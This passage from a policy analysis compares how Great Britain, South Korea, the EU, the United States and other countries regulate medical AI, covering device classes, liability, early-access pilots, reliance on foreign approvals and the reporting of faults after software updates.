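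Other countries have also legislated before Britain. The US Congress authorised change plans for devices in 2022, South Korea passed a separate law on digital medical products in January 2024, and the EU adopted its AI Act later that year. Britain has amended its general device rules but has not passed a law specifically on medical AI.

Regulators can enforce rules on medical AI without a special AI law. In February 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Exer Labs, an American company whose software uses AI to analyse how people move. The agency said the company was promoting the software for diagnosis without the necessary clearance.

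"Comprehensive" rules should cover more than manufacturers. By the Commission's reasoning, they would also cover hospitals, professionals and patients, including those who are injured. They should also apply to the whole UK, but British device reforms would leave out Northern Ireland, which follows the EU's rules, according to Covington's *UK MHRA announces consultation on the indefinite recognition* (2026).

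The UK can make a narrower claim to be first, because it is hard to find another government that has accepted such a wide range of reforms at once, from the classification of software to redress for injured patients. If ministers carry out most of them, the British system could be among the broadest in the world.

### South Korea's separate law

South Korea has the best claim to be first with a dedicated law. Its Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025. It covers digital medical devices, including those that use AI, and medicines combined with digital devices. It also covers products that support people's health without being medical devices, such as some apps that track heart rate.

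The rules for this last group started in January 2026. Makers can notify the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety of their products and apply for a certificate of performance. This resembles the light-touch scheme that participants in the MHRA's workshop wanted for health products that device law doesn't cover, though notification is voluntary.

In January 2025, the ministry also published guidance on approving generative AI devices, which it promoted as the first in the world. A company with a diagnostic tool built on a language model has therefore had Korean guidance to work from for almost two years, while British and American officials are still discussing what a suitable framework would be.

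A second Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI in many sectors. It treats the use of AI in medical devices as "high-impact", so companies must manage risks, ensure human oversight and tell users that a product relies on such AI. For a diagnostic tool, the user is normally the hospital or the doctor, so the patient may still not be told. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about £15,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

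Together, these laws go well beyond those in force in Britain, but they mainly regulate products and the companies behind them. They do much less to settle how a hospital should prepare for a new tool or who compensates a patient when several organisations are partly at fault.

### The EU's two sets of rules

Under the EU's rule for medical software, a product that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and higher if a mistake could cause serious harm. For example, EU guidance puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment in Class III. The Leeds stroke tool only alerts a doctor, so its maker could argue for a lower class. But a company that budgeted for Class IIa in Britain might find the European assessment much more expensive.

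The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers will have to meet standards on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Hospitals will also have duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed applying the AI requirements to medical devices only through device law. That would spare companies two overlapping sets of rules, but it could remove the Act's duties on hospitals. The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class.

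The EU is further ahead on patients' rights. Since August 2026 companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The AI Act also lists emergency triage systems as high-risk in their own right. Under the May agreement, hospitals will have to tell patients from December 2027 when such a system helps make decisions about them, and patients will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. These rules would have given the woman with sepsis a firmer right to know about the software than the Commission's "expectation to be informed".

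She might also have had an easier claim for compensation. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, unlike Britain's Consumer Protection Act. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the injury, a court can presume either once the claimant shows it is likely.

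### Long experience in the United States

The FDA has more practical experience than any of the other regulators, and had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. It regulates them under general device law. Its AI guidance explains what it expects of companies but isn't binding. The broadest guidance document, which covers the whole life of an AI device, came out as a draft in January 2025.

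American law exempts some software that Britain would regulate. Under a 2016 Act, software that makes recommendations to a doctor isn't a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for them and the software doesn't analyse images or signals. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to exempt more of this software from regulatory review. The MHRA treats a note-taking tool that offers diagnostic "insights" as a medical device, but the same tool could fall outside device law in the United States if it showed doctors the basis for those insights clearly enough.

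American rules for hospitals and professionals are piecemeal. Since May 2025, healthcare providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. Texas requires providers to tell patients about AI used in their care. Illinois bans companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation, whereas in Great Britain the maker of a therapy chatbot might be able to self-declare it in Class I. An American patient's protection therefore depends heavily on where they live, so it is hard to call the American rules comprehensive either.

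The table compares the position in early December 2026.

| | Great Britain | EU | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Device regulations in force; the Commission's reforms are policy | Device regulation in force; AI Act duties for devices postponed | Device law in force; most AI documents are guidance | Digital products law and AI law both in force |
| Scope | Mainly devices; the plan adds hospitals, staff and patients | Devices now; hospitals later under the AI Act | Devices, with some federal and state rules for providers | Digital devices, some wellness products and AI companies |
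| Early supervised use | A promise to explore it | No general route | A pilot for some digital devices | Early use of some devices, but only after authorisation |
| Advance approval of changes | In draft regulations | In the AI Act, but not yet applicable to devices | In law since 2022 | Appears to be available under the ministry's rules |
| Monitoring | Surveillance rules since June 2025 | Surveillance and regular safety reports | Incident reports, plus studies the FDA orders | Incident reports and checks by the ministry |
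| Penalties | Notices, prosecution and an unused power to fine | Set by each country; under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Seizures, court orders, fines and prosecution | Suspension, loss of permission, fines and prosecution |

According to Harvey, in 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all came to rely less on approving medical AI before sale and more on checking it in use. Because the Commission's central idea is part of this shift, it is harder to present as a British invention, though it may be easier to defend to companies that sell abroad.

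### World-first access

The promise of "world-first access" is easier to test, because other countries already let patients use some products while the evidence is incomplete. In November 2023 Japan set out a two-step approval process for medical software. A company can use early evidence to get approval for a limited claim, sell the product, and then apply for the full claim once it has results from clinical use.

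In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help people manage chronic conditions, including heart disease and depression. The agency planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas and not enforce some requirements, possibly including authorisation before sale, while the companies collected data. This is close to what the Commission recommended, and the FDA announced it nine months earlier.

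Since 2020, public health insurers in Germany have paid for some CE-marked apps for a trial period, usually a year, while the makers gather evidence that the apps help patients.

The UK would not be the first to give early access on condition that a company produces more evidence. It might be the first to build a national scheme around hospitals that have shown they are ready for AI, which would improve on schemes that mainly assess the company.

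British patients could still be the first in the world to use a particular product, because the MHRA wants to focus the UKCA route on innovative technologies, including AI, that have not been sold elsewhere. But a UKCA mark lets a company sell only in Great Britain, which has about 67 million people, while a CE mark also covers Northern Ireland and the EU, which has around 450 million. A start-up that can afford only one assessment would normally choose the CE mark, even if it took longer.

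Staged authorisation could change that calculation if results from British hospitals also counted abroad. Suppose the Leeds company spent six months in three hospitals under a study plan that its EU notified body and the FDA had both seen in advance. It would then have part of the evidence it needed for two much larger markets. If the MHRA designed the study only for its own decision, the company might have to start again abroad, and early access in Britain would seem like a delay in reaching those markets.

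### Recognising foreign approvals

Britain is making it easier to import medical devices. Its October plan to accept CE-marked devices indefinitely followed a consultation that drew more than 1,000 responses, according to Healthcare Today. Steve Lee of ABHI called the decision "significant and welcome" and said that avoiding unnecessary duplication is fundamental to companies' decisions about where to invest. Gerard Hanratty, a partner at Browne Jacobson, blamed post-Brexit bureaucracy for fragmented investment and less engagement from small firms. Both work with companies that will save money, but the decision also protects hospitals from losing products whose makers would not pay for a second assessment.

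The government originally proposed that EU-certified devices should go through further steps before sale in Great Britain, but it dropped the idea after widespread objections, according to the law firm MWE. The planned route for devices approved in the United States, Canada or Australia at first excluded software, which would have made the new routes of little use to companies selling AI. The government has since reversed that exclusion, as Rory Trust explains in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon.

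Relying on a foreign regulator makes sense when it has already checked the right things. The American route calls for some caution, because manufacturers get most AI devices cleared there by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the MHRA accepted such a device without further checks, the product could enter Britain on the basis of a comparison with an older American device. The evidence may also come from American patients and scanners. The MHRA could deal with this by asking for results from a few British hospitals within the first year, which would be much cheaper than a new assessment.

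Differences between British and EU risk classes could cause a larger problem. The consultation on CE marks, *Medical devices regulations*, proposed a separate reliance route for EU-compliant devices that British rules put in a higher class. Few AI products would need it today, because Britain usually puts software in a lower class than the EU. More could need it if the MHRA's 2027 consultation leads to higher classes in Britain while the EU lowers some of its own.

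Suppose Britain moved a therapy chatbot from Class I to Class IIa, and the EU put it in Class I. A British maker would need an outside assessment, while a French rival could self-declare at home. If the MHRA admitted the French product without a further check, the higher class would bind only companies that used the domestic route, and British patients would get little extra protection. Requiring a check would restore some of the duplication that ministers have just promised to avoid. For products used by people in crisis, requiring a check is still the better choice, provided that the MHRA checks only what the EU didn't assess.

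### Working with the FDA

Under the MHRA-FDA Pioneer Programme, announced in June 2026, the MHRA and the American regulator, the FDA, each create a liaison role within the other. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* reports that the MHRA is recruiting for the post in Washington and that the work will include medical devices and AI. A liaison officer could help British officials hear early about a fault the FDA is investigating, or compare how the two agencies are testing a new kind of model.

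Both agencies will still make their own decisions. The benefit to companies is also uneven, because the MHRA plans to rely on some American approvals but the FDA has no matching arrangement for UKCA certificates. A British company that wants to sell in the US still has to apply to the FDA.

Countries have so far agreed more on principles than on the details that cost companies money. Craven (2025), in *Experts*, summarises an article in *The New England Journal of Medicine* which found that most countries agree on the principles of regulating healthcare AI, but that few joint regulatory efforts have emerged. Much of the technical work remained, and uncertainty about American policy had made collaboration harder. In the same month, HTN reported that the British government was pointing to the MHRA's relationships with the FDA and Health Canada as evidence of progress. Those relationships helped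 produce the shared principles on change plans, but the principles don't specify how many patients a company should include in a test.

### One product in several markets

These differences would affect the Leeds company most when it updated its software. If the FDA had approved a plan for the change, American hospitals could have the new version as soon as it passed its tests. In the EU, a notified body might need to review the same change first. British hospitals would also have to wait if the company had entered the UK market with a CE mark. The company could delay the update everywhere until the last regulator agreed, or run different versions in different countries.

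Running several versions would make faults harder to find. At the rates in the breast screening example, 30 hospitals using the same software could detect the fall in sensitivity in about a month. If the hospitals were split evenly between three versions and only one version had the fault, the ten affected hospitals would need about three months. The company would also have to track which results came from which version.

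Britain and the EU also require faster reporting than the US, giving manufacturers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, while the American limit is usually 30 days. A sensible company would work to the shorter deadline everywhere and send each regulator the same account. Regulators could make this much easier by agreeing on one electronic form, and each could keep its own approval powers. A hospital in Leeds would then be more likely to hear about a fault that doctors first noticed in Houston.
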